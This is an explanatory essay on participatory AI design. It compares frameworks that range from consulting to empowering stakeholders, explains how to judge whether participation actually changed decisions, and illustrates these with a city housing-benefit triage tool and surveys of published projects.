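# Tactics for increasing stakeholder participation in AI design, from consulting to empowering, and how to sequence them

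## What are the choices in involving people in AI design?

Participatory AI is the practice of giving people outside the development team a part in decisions about an AI system. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, including people who use it, operate it or are subject to it. Affected groups are the narrower set of people whose lives the system's outputs change, whether or not they use it. Participation can range from filling in a survey to holding a veto over the whole project. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a study that maps participatory AI projects, finds that researchers and practitioners use the term "participatory AI" inconsistently. The study excludes user tests that give testers no influence over any decision, as well as projects that only reuse public data.

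Designing an AI system involves a series of decisions. Suppose a city wants software that ranks applications for housing benefit so that caseworkers open the most urgent files first. Someone has to decide whether to build it at all, since a few more caseworkers might clear the backlog. Someone has to define the problem, which could be that the queue is too slow or that the wrong people wait in it. Someone chooses the data, most likely past applications and caseworkers' decisions on them, which can carry old prejudices into the new tool. The developers also need an objective, the quantity that the model learns to predict. Predicting who is "likely to face eviction within a month" would produce a very different queue from predicting who is "likely to qualify".

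The next choice is the error threshold, the score above which a file counts as urgent. If it is too high, the tool misses desperate families, and if it is too low, it marks too many families as urgent. The designers then decide whether the interface shows caseworkers a number or a reason, and whether it shows applicants anything. At deployment, someone decides which offices get the tool and whether staff may overrule it. Monitoring includes the awkward question of who can switch the tool off.

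A tenant in arrears can have a good opinion on most of these choices without knowing how the model computes a score. By default, though, the city agency makes them all as the project owner, the organisation that runs the project and decides how others take part.

Researchers often group these decisions into four stages: problem formulation, dataset development, model design and training, and deployment and monitoring. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) sorted 37 participatory projects this way in *RelAItionship Building*. Eleven involved people at every stage. For individual stages, they counted 11 projects at deployment and monitoring, 10 at dataset development, 8 at problem formulation and only 5 at model design and training, with some projects counted more than once. They picked the projects for variety, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Still, model design and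 training, the stage with the fewest projects, is where developers set the objective, which determines who waits in the city's case.

### Five questions about taking part

Dividing a project into stages helps its owner decide when to involve people, but not how. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a short workshop paper by four researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft Research, divides the problem into four questions: why the project needs participation, what is open to discussion, which stakeholders should take part, and what form their participation takes. A fifth question applies to all four: how much power do participants have in relation to one another and to the designers and engineers?

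For the benefit tool, the agency might want participation because complaints forced it to abandon its last system, or because it thinks applicants have a right to a say. It might open the wording of the decision letter to discussion but not the threshold. It might invite caseworkers, whom it employs and can find, but not applicants. It might send a questionnaire or hold six evening workshops. Each of these choices affects how much power participants have. Even in workshops, applicants may have little influence if the agency has already signed the contract with the software vendor.

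The paper's diagram is titled "Tactics for Increasing Participation in AI". A tactic is any particular way of involving people, such as a survey or a workshop. According to the caption, the tactics range from consulting to empowering, and the choices are "sequential decisions" that practitioners and researchers need to make, though whether they need to be made in that order is a separate question.

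Delgado and colleagues drew the five questions from theory. They read across nine traditions of participation in design, political theory and social science, and looked for questions that all of them answer, each in its own way. They also analysed 56 publications on participatory AI and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. In the projects the interviewees described, most of the questions were settled before stakeholders were invited. Interviewees reported that mandates from above largely fixed what could be discussed and who took part. In some public-sector projects, legislation required a risk-assessment tool, so stakeholders could discuss how to deploy it but not whether to. Project owners decided most of the rest, including who counted as a stakeholder and whether the participants had to reach a consensus.

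### The 2023 grid

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) revises a framework that the same four authors published in 2021. In the 2021 version, power was a fifth question that cut across the other four, and the tactics in the diagram already ran from consulting to empowering. The 2023 version turns that range into the horizontal axis of a grid called "Parameters of Participation", with four positions called modes, and lists the other four questions down the side. Three of the authors built the grid by grouping ideas from the nine traditions on a virtual whiteboard and arguing through several rounds until they agreed. The grid therefore rests on their judgement, and they did not use evidence about which kinds of participation work to order the columns.

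In the *consult* mode, stakeholders give preferences or opinions and the project owner decides what to do with them. For example, the city might poll applicants on which hardships should weigh most. In *include*, stakeholders discuss and weigh options that the owner has defined, as when a panel of residents compares three thresholds that the developers have prepared. In *collaborate*, stakeholders help create the options as well as judge them. Tenants and caseworkers might draft the ranking criteria with the developers. In *own*, which the 2021 paper called empowering, stakeholders decide both the outcome and the process for reaching it. A tenants' association would set the agenda, choose who sits on the panel and be able to drop the project.

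Participation moves from "include" to "collaborate" when stakeholders write the options, and from "collaborate" to "own" when they write the rules.

The grid below contains examples from the 2023 paper. Where the paper's text does not tie an example to one mode, the choice of column is based on the definitions above.

| Question | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why involve people? | To improve the user experience | To bring the system closer to stakeholders' values | To shape the system's scope and purpose | To equalise power between stakeholders and designers |
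| What is on the table? | The user interface, such as how it explains outputs | The model's features, objective or decision threshold | The wider social system around the technology | The whole project, including the questions it asks |
| Who takes part? | People the project team can easily reach | A random sample meant to reflect the range of public views | People whom a partner community helps to choose | Community members throughout the project's life |
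| What form does it take? | Ranking options in a poll | Discussing the trade-offs between set options | Creating prototypes together | Setting the procedure for deliberation and deciding the outcome |

Delgado and colleagues placed 80 published projects on the grid, and most fell towards the consult end. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* reports that none of the 80 let stakeholders rule out AI, but Yang and Delgado (2024) put the share at 5% in their summary of the paper.

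The authors call the grid a "descriptive schema" and deny that it makes ownership the right goal for every project. They also don't want projects graded by mode alone, but by how the answers to the four questions combine to give stakeholders more or less agency. That position is sensible, but a scale from "consult" to "own" is hard not to read as running from worse to better, and some of their own claims encourage that reading. They describe owning as the most substantive form of participation. They also reject several interviewees' argument that any participation is better than none, because a token exercise can exploit the people in it or crowd out something better.

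Another weakness is that two careful teams could well assign the same project to different modes. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of studies in which people think through possible future technologies, adopted the four modes but needed its own detailed definitions to apply them. Kim and colleagues also coded their 37 projects by mode. Two of them did the coding and settled it in weekly meetings, and eight projects ended up, wholly or partly, in a category for cases with too little documentation or a poor fit to the scale.

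### Ladders, cubes and workshops

In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an American who had worked on citizen involvement in federal programmes, ranked participation by how much power it gives people. The ladder's eight rungs, from the bottom, are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains that the rungs fall into three bands. In the lowest, non-participation, officials educate people or manipulate them into support. In the middle band, tokenism, people may speak but their words carry little weight. Only the top band amounts to citizen power.

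Arnstein put consultation in the middle band of her ladder, but the grid starts with it and has no columns for informing or managing people. A project whose organisers never meant to act on the answers can therefore still be classed as "consult", alongside one whose organisers rewrote the system in response. Critics call the first kind "participation-washing", which means using participation to make a decision look legitimate when the participants could not change it. Such projects are easier to identify with Arnstein's lower rungs than with the grid.

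Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, adapt the ladder for AI. They report that conventional AI practice leaves users on the informing or consultation rungs at best, and they propose four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers whose only input is an optional survey or feedback form. The second and third tiers differ mainly in who is in charge, with private organisations running the second and government agencies the third. The tiers therefore rank institutions as well as participation, and moving from private to government control does not necessarily give people more say.

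In 2006, the political scientist Archon Fung proposed an alternative to the ladder, which the literature calls the democracy cube. It separates three things that a ladder combines: who participates, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority they have. *(W5) Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, a set of notes on Fung's article, lists five levels of authority. At the lowest, participants get little beyond some personal benefit. At the next levels, they may influence officials by what they say, formally advise them, govern jointly with them, or hold power directly. Fung places advice in the middle, as a form of indirect power, while Arnstein considered it tokenism, so the two would judge the city's poll of applicants differently.

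The 2023 grid combines the ladder's ordered scale of power with the cube's separate treatment of people and methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has a five-level spectrum (inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower) that matches the grid fairly closely, except that it keeps the bottom level, where people only receive information.

Participatory approaches to AI also have political roots in participatory design. This began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where workers and their unions wanted a say over the technology that was about to change their jobs. Delgado and colleagues trace its aim of equalising power between stakeholders and designers to that origin in labour organising. *Participatory AI* (2025) applies five principles from the participatory design literature to AI and adds four design challenges that came out of about a year's work with AI in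 practice.

It helps to see how differently three of the nine traditions would treat the same decision, say the city's urgency threshold.

One choice is to have people rank a set of options and combine their rankings using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one ranking. The city would show a few hundred applicants a list of possible thresholds, have them rank the list, and compute a collective order. This is quick and it scales, but it assumes that people can express what they want by ranking a list that technical experts drew up. An applicant who thinks the city should phone everybody in arrears instead of using scores would have no way to express that in the ranking.

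Deliberation theory developed in reaction to this sort of aggregation. In deliberation, people listen, argue and may change their minds. The city would draw a random sample of residents, bring in caseworkers and an expert on the model's errors, and let the group discuss the harms of each threshold and who would bear them. The argument for this approach is that people learn, so their preferences may change once they have heard the evidence. A poll records only the preferences they had before.

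Participatory design requires even more of people because they have to make something. Applicants and developers would meet on neutral ground, act out an application or tell the story of one that went wrong, and build a rough prototype together. Participatory design tends to involve the people a decision will affect, especially marginalised people, whereas deliberation involves a cross-section of the public. Delgado and colleagues report a longstanding complaint among its advocates that polls leave researchers with the power to translate what people said into what the system does.

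The remaining traditions fall in between. In user-centred design, the common approach in industry, designers consult end users about their needs and then test designs on them. Service design also includes other people the service affects. Participatory action research gives participants the most say in the process, because they help to choose the research questions.

### Is higher better?

People who run participation exercises have long been wary of ladders that rank more participation as better. A guide to participation by the British charity Involve (2014) has a section headed "More participation is not necessarily better". The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against democratising AI in particular. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise his argument, participation takes money and time and can lead to less well-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power or pervasive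 effects on people's lives would justify it, but Himmelreich thinks AI systems create neither. Where they coerce, he thinks it is because they operate in a sector that was already coercive, such as public administration or the courts.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that this objection considers AI one application at a time. Medicine, finance and the justice system all use AI now, and nobody can opt out of all of them. But they don't claim that more participation is always better, and they want representative groups to take part, not everyone. The dispute matters less for the city's tool, because a benefits office is already a coercive setting, and Himmelreich treats such settings separately. The objection has more force against a citizens' jury on a music recommender.

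Maas and Moreno Inglés also explain why the disagreement over ladders persists. They argue that participation can be a means to a better system, or valuable in itself because it gives people power over things that govern them, and that this second kind of value appears only on the top rungs. If so, a higher rung is better for a project meant to empower people, but not for one meant to produce a decision letter people can understand. Whether higher is better therefore depends on the first row of the grid.

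A second objection to ladders is that they put a whole project on one rung, when it may involve people more in some respects than in others. The grid avoids this by answering each question separately. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) applies it to exercises in which members of the public help to write rules for a chatbot's behaviour. In one of these, the AI company Anthropic had a representative sample of 1,000 American adults vote on candidate principles or submit their own, and the principles with wide support went into the rules. Suresh and colleagues place such exercises at "include" for their purpose and for who takes part, but at "consult" for what is on the table and for the form. Participants had no say over whether the company develops the model or what people may use it for, and nothing guaranteed that their input would change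 how it behaves.

The coding by Kim and colleagues also supports this. They gave 37 projects a total of 46 labels across the four modes, because several projects fit more than one. One project, in which Dan Calacci and Alex Pentland built tools for workers to audit the algorithms that manage them, appears under include, collaborate and own, and also under the category for unclear cases.

The grid's rows cover the project as a whole, with a single row for "what is on the table" however many decisions that includes. Rosenfeld Media's *A Typology of Participation in Participatory Research*, a talk that draws on work in child welfare and foster care, divides the project by stage instead, so that the level of participation can change over time. The city would need both the grid and the division by stage. It would also need a separate grid for each decision, because caseworkers might design the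 interface with the developers while a residents' panel weighs three thresholds and applicants answer a survey about the decision letter. The grid has no column for decisions in which nobody outside the agency had a say, which may be the case for the first decision, whether to build the tool at all.

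## How can we tell whether participation changed who decides?

Suppose the city holds six evening workshops on its benefit tool and then calls participation a success. The city could mean that applicants were heard, because they spoke and someone took notes, or that they were satisfied, according to the forms they filled in on the last evening. It could also mean that the tool changed, because the developers lowered the urgency threshold, or that power over the tool changed, because the agency can no longer move that threshold unless a tenants' panel agrees.

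Reports on participatory projects often treat participants' satisfaction, changes to the tool, and changes in who decides as one result, though each can happen without the others. Applicants can be satisfied with a workshop even if nobody reads the notes. Developers can lower the tool's threshold after hearing from applicants and raise it again months later, because they still control it. A tenants' panel may have a veto and never use it, so the tool stays the same even though the agency now needs the panel's approval to change it.

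An attendance list can show that people had a hearing, and a questionnaire can show that they were satisfied, but neither contains information about the tool. Satisfaction is a particularly poor guide because people who spend several evenings learning how a system works may come to trust it more whether or not it improves. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a review of 95 participatory AI projects, Magana Arango and Shilton (2025) distinguish trust, a property of people, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. They think participation can raise participants' trust, but they call its link to trustworthiness "complex and unproven".

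Stakeholders influenced a decision about the system if it came out differently because of them, or if nobody could make it without their consent. To show that a decision came out differently because of residents, the city would have to name the decision, because "residents shaped the tool" could refer to the threshold or to the wording of a letter. It would also have to judge what would have happened without the workshops. If the developers were going to lower the threshold anyway, the residents agreed with the decision but didn't influence it.

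### What would have happened anyway?

Political scientists face the same problem with citizens' panels, whose recommendations governments are usually free to ignore. They commonly look for each recommendation in later policy documents. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith studied what became of 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 Spanish municipalities. But a match between a proposal and a policy doesn't show that the proposal caused the policy, because the government may have wanted it all along.

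In 2017, 40 randomly selected residents of the Brussels region spent four days discussing transport and produced 74 ideas for a ten-year mobility plan. *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) found 48 of them in the first version of the plan, but only 32 in full. The other 16 had lost their concrete measures or been narrowed. For example, a request for the police to pay more attention to road safety became a small bicycle unit.

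Vrydagh then compared the ideas with the regional government's coalition agreement and the transport minister's party programme, both from 2014. Of the 32 ideas that the plan took up in full, 25 matched the agenda in those documents or made small additions to it, and seven were new. None of the 74 ideas contradicted that agenda.

Even seven is probably too many. The civil servants who drafted the plan don't publish their own agenda, so the documents can't show which ideas they already had. When Vrydagh interviewed seven people involved in the process, one policymaker recalled having "discovered nothing" in the content of the residents' ideas. The interviews also showed that comparing documents could understate the residents' influence. The panel had asked for a road toll that only people from outside Brussels would pay, and Vrydagh had scored the plan's charge per kilometre for everyone as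 a partial match. But the panel's version would have broken European law, and the officials thought their charge kept to the residents' aims.

The interviews also revealed an influence that couldn't be found in the documents. The plan took a clear position against cars when the press was hostile to the transport administration. The officials said the panel's support gave them the confidence to stand by the plan and an argument to use with politicians. The residents may therefore have done more to get the plan passed than to change its contents.

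Berlin's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate made 47 recommendations. RIFS's *Berlin Senate Adopts Most of the Recommendations of the Citizens' Assembly* (2023), a notice from the research institute that advised the assembly, reports that the city government promised to adopt 42 of them partly or fully. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* applies a stricter test to the same assembly, which is whether the decision would have happened without it. On that test, only a small share of the proposals influenced policy. They did so by encouraging policymakers, enriching a policy or breaking a deadlock. Many of the others overlapped with policies that Berlin already had or was planning.

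Neither case involves AI, but the same method works for AI projects and is easier to apply there, because developers can save a dated copy of the planned objective, features and threshold before the first workshop. Anyone can later compare that copy with what the agency deployed. Reviewers would still need interviews to find out whether residents caused the changes, because developers drop plans for many unrelated reasons.

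When a decision requires consent, such as from a tenants' panel with a veto, the test is whether the agency could have gone ahead over the panel's objection and whether it can abolish the panel, not whether the threshold moved. If a fixed voting rule determines the outcome, an analyst can calculate each voter's share of control.

### What a project should write down

Most of these judgements require decent records, which many projects don't keep. Only 57 of the 95 projects reviewed by Magana Arango and Shilton described their methods in enough detail for the researchers to match them to stages of development.

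*Voices in the Loop*, by Rashid Mushkani, a researcher at the Montreal AI institute Mila, proposes recording at least which groups or organisations took part, at what stage, which decision points they influenced, and the mechanism that turned their input into a decision.

A useful record for the city would be that, during model design, a panel of applicants and caseworkers compared three thresholds, and the agency adopted the majority's choice under a rule it had published beforehand. An outsider could check this by asking for the rule, the vote and the threshold now in use. A record that the city "engaged residents throughout development" would not allow such a check.

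Mushkani treats the four items as a minimum standard for documentation, not as proof of good participation. That is wise, because they don't record what the agency intended at the start. A city could choose a threshold before consulting residents, truthfully fill in the stage, the people and the mechanism, and then list the threshold as a decision that residents influenced. The record needs a fifth item, the agency's plan before it consulted anyone.

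### The participation ledger

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, goes much further and designs a "participation ledger", a machine-readable log that links what people contributed to what the developers changed, and then to tests of whether the change worked. The worked example is a tool that generates pictures of possible public spaces for planning workshops.

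Participants notice that prompts for a waterfront promenade produce pictures without a continuous path for wheelchairs. A facilitator enters this in the ledger as a *contribution*, along with the prompt, the participants' reasons, the date and the contributors' role. The entry also sets out what people consented to, what the organisation may use the material for, how long it may keep it and what it pays. A community group might let the developers use its prompts to test the system but not to train it.

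The developers then rewrite a shared prompt template and add a rule that requires visible ramps and continuous paths. They log this as a *change* and have to cite the contribution that led to it. They also attach a *test*, a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined. The first version of the model passes. Later the developers update the model and rerun the test, and the updated model fails because the wheelchair paths have disappeared. Without the test, a routine update could have undone the participants' work without anyone noticing.

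Enforcement comes from what Mushkani calls a capability voucher. An authorised steward, often a community organisation, can use one to pause the picture generator until the developers have fixed the fault and the model passes the test. The voucher is only a recorded request unless an organisation has agreed to honour it, either in its contracts or through software that blocks a release when a test fails.

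When an old test catches a new fault, the people who contributed the test earn participation credits, which the organisation converts into pay under its own policy. Credits can go to a pseudonym or a whole workshop, so contributors don't have to reveal who they are.

The ledger would be good evidence that a system changed, because the tests compare its behaviour before and after, but weaker evidence of why it changed. A link from a contribution to a change records what the developers say they did in response, and Mushkani says it doesn't establish cause. Each entry has a cryptographic fingerprint that makes later edits and deletions detectable, but fingerprints can't reveal an awkward complaint that a developer never logged. Mushkani names such selective linking as a primary risk and suggests that stewards co-sign changes or refuse to release a change that lacks its links. People might also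 write worthless tests to collect credits, or an organisation might use the ledger to monitor its critics.

Nobody had used the ledger in a live system when Mushkani published the design in February 2026. Mushkani had only checked that a data format could hold sample entries, and had studied the documents of four urban AI projects in the Montreal area to see how much of the required evidence they contained. Three of the projects described how they recruited people, one gave its terms of payment, and none fully documented the links from contributions to changes. One project reported 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations, but its documents didn't link any specific feedback to a specific change. Mushkani had co-written papers on three of these projects, so even researchers with a strong interest in participation don't seem to keep such records routinely.

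### Two surveys of the field

Delgado and colleagues drew their 80 papers from the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, and from leading AI conferences. They kept papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. Two of the researchers coded the papers by the questions and modes in their grid and resolved disagreements by discussion.

All 80 projects let stakeholders shape the interface. Eight let them give input on the model, and eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI, partly because the collection included only projects that were AI projects from the start.

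Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Three projects involved community members from beginning to end. Of the 68 that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 met them only once. None of the 80 brought stakeholders in early to discuss how participation should work, which is the kind of control that defines the grid's "own" mode.

The atlas in *Voices in the Loop* gives a much more hopeful picture. Of its 131 projects, Mushkani coded 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance. Only 6 were public consultations, 6 were participatory audits and 3 were co-governance. People took part in framing the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in 9. Many projects were counted at several stages.

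| | Delgado and colleagues | *Voices in the Loop* |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 80 | 131 |
| Main sources | Papers from computing and AI conferences | An earlier review of 95 projects, plus searches of research and practice |
| Condition for entry | The paper describes participatory methods in the design of an AI system | Public documents show a way for stakeholders to influence decisions |
| Purpose or problem | 8 projects (10%) | 85 projects (65%) |
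| Model | 8 projects (10%) | 16 in training (12%), 9 in development (7%) |

The conditions for entry explain much of the difference. A project that gave people no say in any decision could count among the 80 if its paper described participatory methods, but it could not enter the atlas, so the small number of consultations there does not show that consultation is rare. Mushkani also sought out cases of participation in governance, such as community-run language technology and public registers of algorithms.

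The categories also differ. Delgado and colleagues counted projects that involved people in order to shape the system's purpose, while the atlas counts documented participation at the problem-framing stage. The label "community-led" describes who runs a project but doesn't identify any decision that came out differently.

Neither collection is complete. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed work in human-computer interaction journals and policy institute reports. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. The evidence for 25 of the entries has the lowest of three grades.

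In both surveys, though, around a tenth of the projects gave people a part in building the model itself. This was also the rarest single stage for participation in the collection by Kim and colleagues. The pattern appears in all three collections despite their different selection rules, so the scarcity is probably real.

Both surveys mostly measure whether stakeholders had an opportunity to influence decisions, rather than whether they did. A paper in which stakeholders "shape the interface" may describe one session of comments that the designers later ignored, and the atlas requires only that stakeholders *can* influence a decision. It is even harder to tell how long any power lasted, because the atlas has end dates for only 29 projects.

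The review by Magana Arango and Shilton doesn't fill this gap, because they coded the projects' theories, their methods and the development tasks that participants shared with experts, but not what changed as a result. They searched Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish for material from 2017 to 2024, picked projects for variety and stopped when new ones added nothing different. The atlas includes their 95 projects, so the review and the atlas aren't independent evidence. Some of the evidence is no longer available, including Colombia's AI policy website, which went offline when a new government took office.

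A finding can look better supported than it is when later papers repeat it. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026), a review of 26 papers on justice in participatory AI, says that stakeholders mostly give input on separate details instead of making key decisions. But it cites Delgado and colleagues for this, so it adds no new evidence on the point.

### What to ask of each case

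How often participation changes who decides is something that no survey has yet measured, which leaves the evidence from individual projects. A project with poor records may still have given people real power, and in that case the right verdict is "unknown". For any project that claims influence, these are the questions to ask:

- Which decision could stakeholders affect, and what did the project owner plan to do before involving them?
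- How did their input reach the people who made the decision?
- What came out differently, and could something other than the participation explain it?
- Could the owner have gone ahead without their agreement?
- Who could take that power away again, and did it outlast the project?
- Does anyone outside the project team confirm the account?

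## What is participation for, and which decisions are open to it?

The purpose of participation limits its scope, meaning the set of decisions that stakeholders may inform or make. The city has no reason to ask applicants whether it should build the benefit tool if it only wants them to understand its decision letter. But if it thinks applicants have a right to a say in how it treats them, it has no good reason to limit that say to the letter.

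Delgado and colleagues call the first purpose instrumental, because it aims at a better outcome, and the second normative, because it gives people a say even if the outcome is no better. A better outcome can mean that the system comes closer to what stakeholders value, or that it brings its designers more profit or legitimacy, and a project can do better by one measure while doing worse by the other.

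The two views lead to different tactics, as they did with workplace technology in the 1970s and 1980s. In the Scandinavian projects where participatory design began, researchers pursued workplace democracy by helping workers learn about new technologies and helping unions negotiate over them (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, *Power to the People?*, 2022). In the United States, large companies that made office technology involved end users in design to raise quality and save time and money. Customers got somewhat better products, but participants did not need to benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

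The city faces the same choice. If it wants to reduce the tool's errors, it should interview applicants whose cases went wrong before, and stop when the interviews no longer add anything new. A vote would do little to reduce errors. But if applicants have a right to a say, they have it even when they teach the developers nothing, and the city needs a procedure with some authority, such as a panel whose consent it must obtain.

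A third possible aim is acceptance. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that designers have used participatory methods where they expected the public to resist a product, and that development agencies used them to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Acceptance is the easiest of these aims to abuse, because a workshop can win people over without changing anything.

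### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of participation. The first, *participation as work*, is the labour that machine learning depends on. The people who do it include the photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet, a dataset of millions of labelled images, and the online workers who labelled them. They also include anyone who classifies photos to pass a website's security check, or whose phone supplies Google Maps with traffic data. Much of this work is done without consent, credit or pay.

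In *participation as consultation*, designers ask people for their views at particular moments in a short project, through methods such as workshops or online platforms. *Participation as justice* is a long partnership that benefits both sides. Suresh and colleagues take it to include the community helping to decide whether to build the model.

Sloane and colleagues set conditions for participation as work, as consultation and as partnership. People who do the work should be able to refuse it, and should be paid if they agree. Organisers should design a consultation for the specific place and people involved. A partnership has to last, which means setting aside money for more participation as a product spreads to new places. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can meet this last condition, and think it may be impossible to design a truly just product in a commercial setting.

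It is debatable whether people participate in AI design when they don't know their labour contributes to it. Birhane and colleagues hold that participants must know they are taking part. Someone who clicks on pictures of traffic lights to log in also makes no decision about any AI system. The practical argument for calling this labour participation is that it draws attention to what companies owe these people.

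Birhane and colleagues sort projects by purpose. In some, the organisers want *better performance*, so they give people small, predefined tasks such as labelling data. The paper's example is the Data Cards Playbook, a set of templates and group exercises for documenting datasets. The playbook can improve a dataset, but participants have little or no room to discuss what someone will later build with the data, which could be a system for targeting refugees.

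Other projects aim at a *better process*, through focus groups, user studies or co-design. Participants can change the product and sometimes its goals, but the organisers still set the agenda, and participants can't question whether the product should exist. They can do that only in *collective exploration*, where a community sets the agenda based on its own needs and can drop the tool altogether. Birhane and colleagues say this is rare in AI, partly because it is slow and expensive.

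They give a Māori language project in New Zealand as an example of participation throughout. Over ten days in 2018, the community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, enough to build speech recognition. It then withheld the recordings from companies and adopted rules requiring any technology built with the data to directly and primarily benefit Māori.

The remaining case is Masakhane, an online community that works on translation for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles, and produced 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could still use the results to build products that bring little benefit to speakers of these languages.

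Masakhane fits more than one aim, since its members wanted better translation but also ran the project themselves. Masakhane's members and the Māori community annotated data, as the ImageNet workers did, but unlike those workers they also chose the agenda. The Māori community also kept control of the result.

### Is a little better than nothing?

Participation-washing often begins with a requirement to involve people. Sloane and colleagues describe cities that made participation workshops part of the approval process for building projects. The workshops could then become performances in which experts ignored what people told them. Birhane and colleagues give an example from the 1920s, when British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement.

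Critics argue that this sort of participation can be worse than none. Arnstein, who devised the ladder of participation, wrote that it "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. In *Democratizing AI*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Gilman adds that participation that is only for show breeds distrust and can alienate communities from politics. Participants also lose time, which matters especially to people with two jobs.

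Some practitioners, by contrast, told Delgado and colleagues that any participation is better than none. One in industry admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours" but counted getting closer to the ideal as a win. The same person said that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues reasonably call this a straw man, since nobody was asking for it. But the worry about people's time is fair, and the critics share it.

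Practitioners compare a two-hour session with no session, and by that standard it probably helps, because the team may learn something. Critics look at how the organisation uses the session afterwards. If the city tells its council that "residents shaped the tool", a tenant who objects later will find it harder to get a hearing. The same session can therefore be useful or harmful, depending on what the city claims about it.

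There is little evidence on how often either happens. Gilman cites a 2008 review of environmental decisions, which found that participation was associated, on average, with better quality, legitimacy and capacity. But an average over many processes is weak evidence about the token ones, and Gilman stresses that good results depend on high-quality participation.

One precaution is to announce beforehand what participants can change. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, includes a "mandate and limits" document that sets out the scope, timeframe, authority and boundaries of the discussion. Gilman also wants organisers to be clear about which decisions are open, but thinks they should be willing to change their goals if the public has different ones. Otherwise an organisation could write clear terms of reference that leave out everything important.

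### From whether to build to what the screen says

Most projects in the survey by Delgado and colleagues opened little besides the interface, but lay participants can contribute to the earlier decisions too.

In 2019, tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn learned that their landlord planned to replace their keys with facial recognition. As Gilman recounts, they worried that the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour, and that the landlord would use the data for evictions or share it with the police. Nobody had offered them a say in the decision, so they protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.

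Participants can influence whether a system gets built only early on, because once an agency has a plan, its staff have a reason to defend it. Amsterdam already had a plan when it consulted people on its welfare algorithm. Building the wrong system can do serious harm. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) cites a fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency that wrongly flagged people in over 90% of its cases. The agency had used it for more than two years before finding out. Environmental law suggests that early participation can stop a project. Gilman reports that the public process for US environmental impact statements has sometimes led agencies to abandon projects likely to meet public disapproval.

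The next decision is what problem the tool should solve. People who use a service can say whether the problem exists and whether a different one matters more, and staff may know this too. One developer at a public agency told Kawakami and colleagues that its leaders had wanted a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any, which would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate. Management targets can close this decision to participants. An industry researcher told Delgado and colleagues that goals came from the top of the organisation, and that standing up for stakeholders meant fighting with management. Funders can do the same by expecting a project to serve their interests.

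Then someone has to choose the outcome the model predicts. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, discuss software that US healthcare providers used to find patients with complex needs. It used past spending as a stand-in for need. Black Americans had less access to care, so they had spent less, and the software tended to underestimate their risk. Martin and colleagues think that involving Black patients at this stage would probably have prevented the error. That is plausible, since someone who has gone without treatment knows that a low bill doesn't mean good health, but a health economist might have caught it too. This decision is often closed to participants because it looks technical. It can also depend on what data exists. The city has records of who qualified for benefit,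 but perhaps none of who lost their home.

Similar questions arise about the data. Participants in the study by Kawakami and colleagues asked whether "reunification" in child-welfare records had always meant returning a child to a parent. A family or a caseworker may know the answer when a data scientist doesn't. Birhane and colleagues cite another project, in which researchers hired young former gang members to interpret tweets from that setting. Even so, *The Situate AI Guidebook* gives data and modelling as an example of a workshop that only AI practitioners need to attend, which would exclude the people best placed to explain what "reunification" meant.

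Lay participants can help set the error threshold by saying which mistake is worse. One question from the same study was how to weigh false alarms against missed cases, given what each would mean for the people concerned. An applicant can answer that without knowing statistics, as long as someone explains the choice in terms of what happens to families rather than error rates. But if caseworkers can open only 50 urgent files a day, the staffing budget has more or less set the threshold already.

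The interface is the easiest part of an AI system to open to participation. Gilman describes a food-service worker who lost his job in the pandemic and had to upload identity documents to claim unemployment insurance. The website didn't fully work on smartphones, which about a third of low-income people rely on to get online. A test with a few claimants would probably have exposed the fault. Interface changes can't fix a tool that predicts the wrong thing, but they are usually cheap and don't threaten anyone's plans, which may be why owners offer them so readily.

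After launch, applicants and caseworkers are likely to notice errors before the developers do. Agencies studied by Kawakami and colleagues tended to discuss maintenance only at deployment, when it may be too late to find people to do it.

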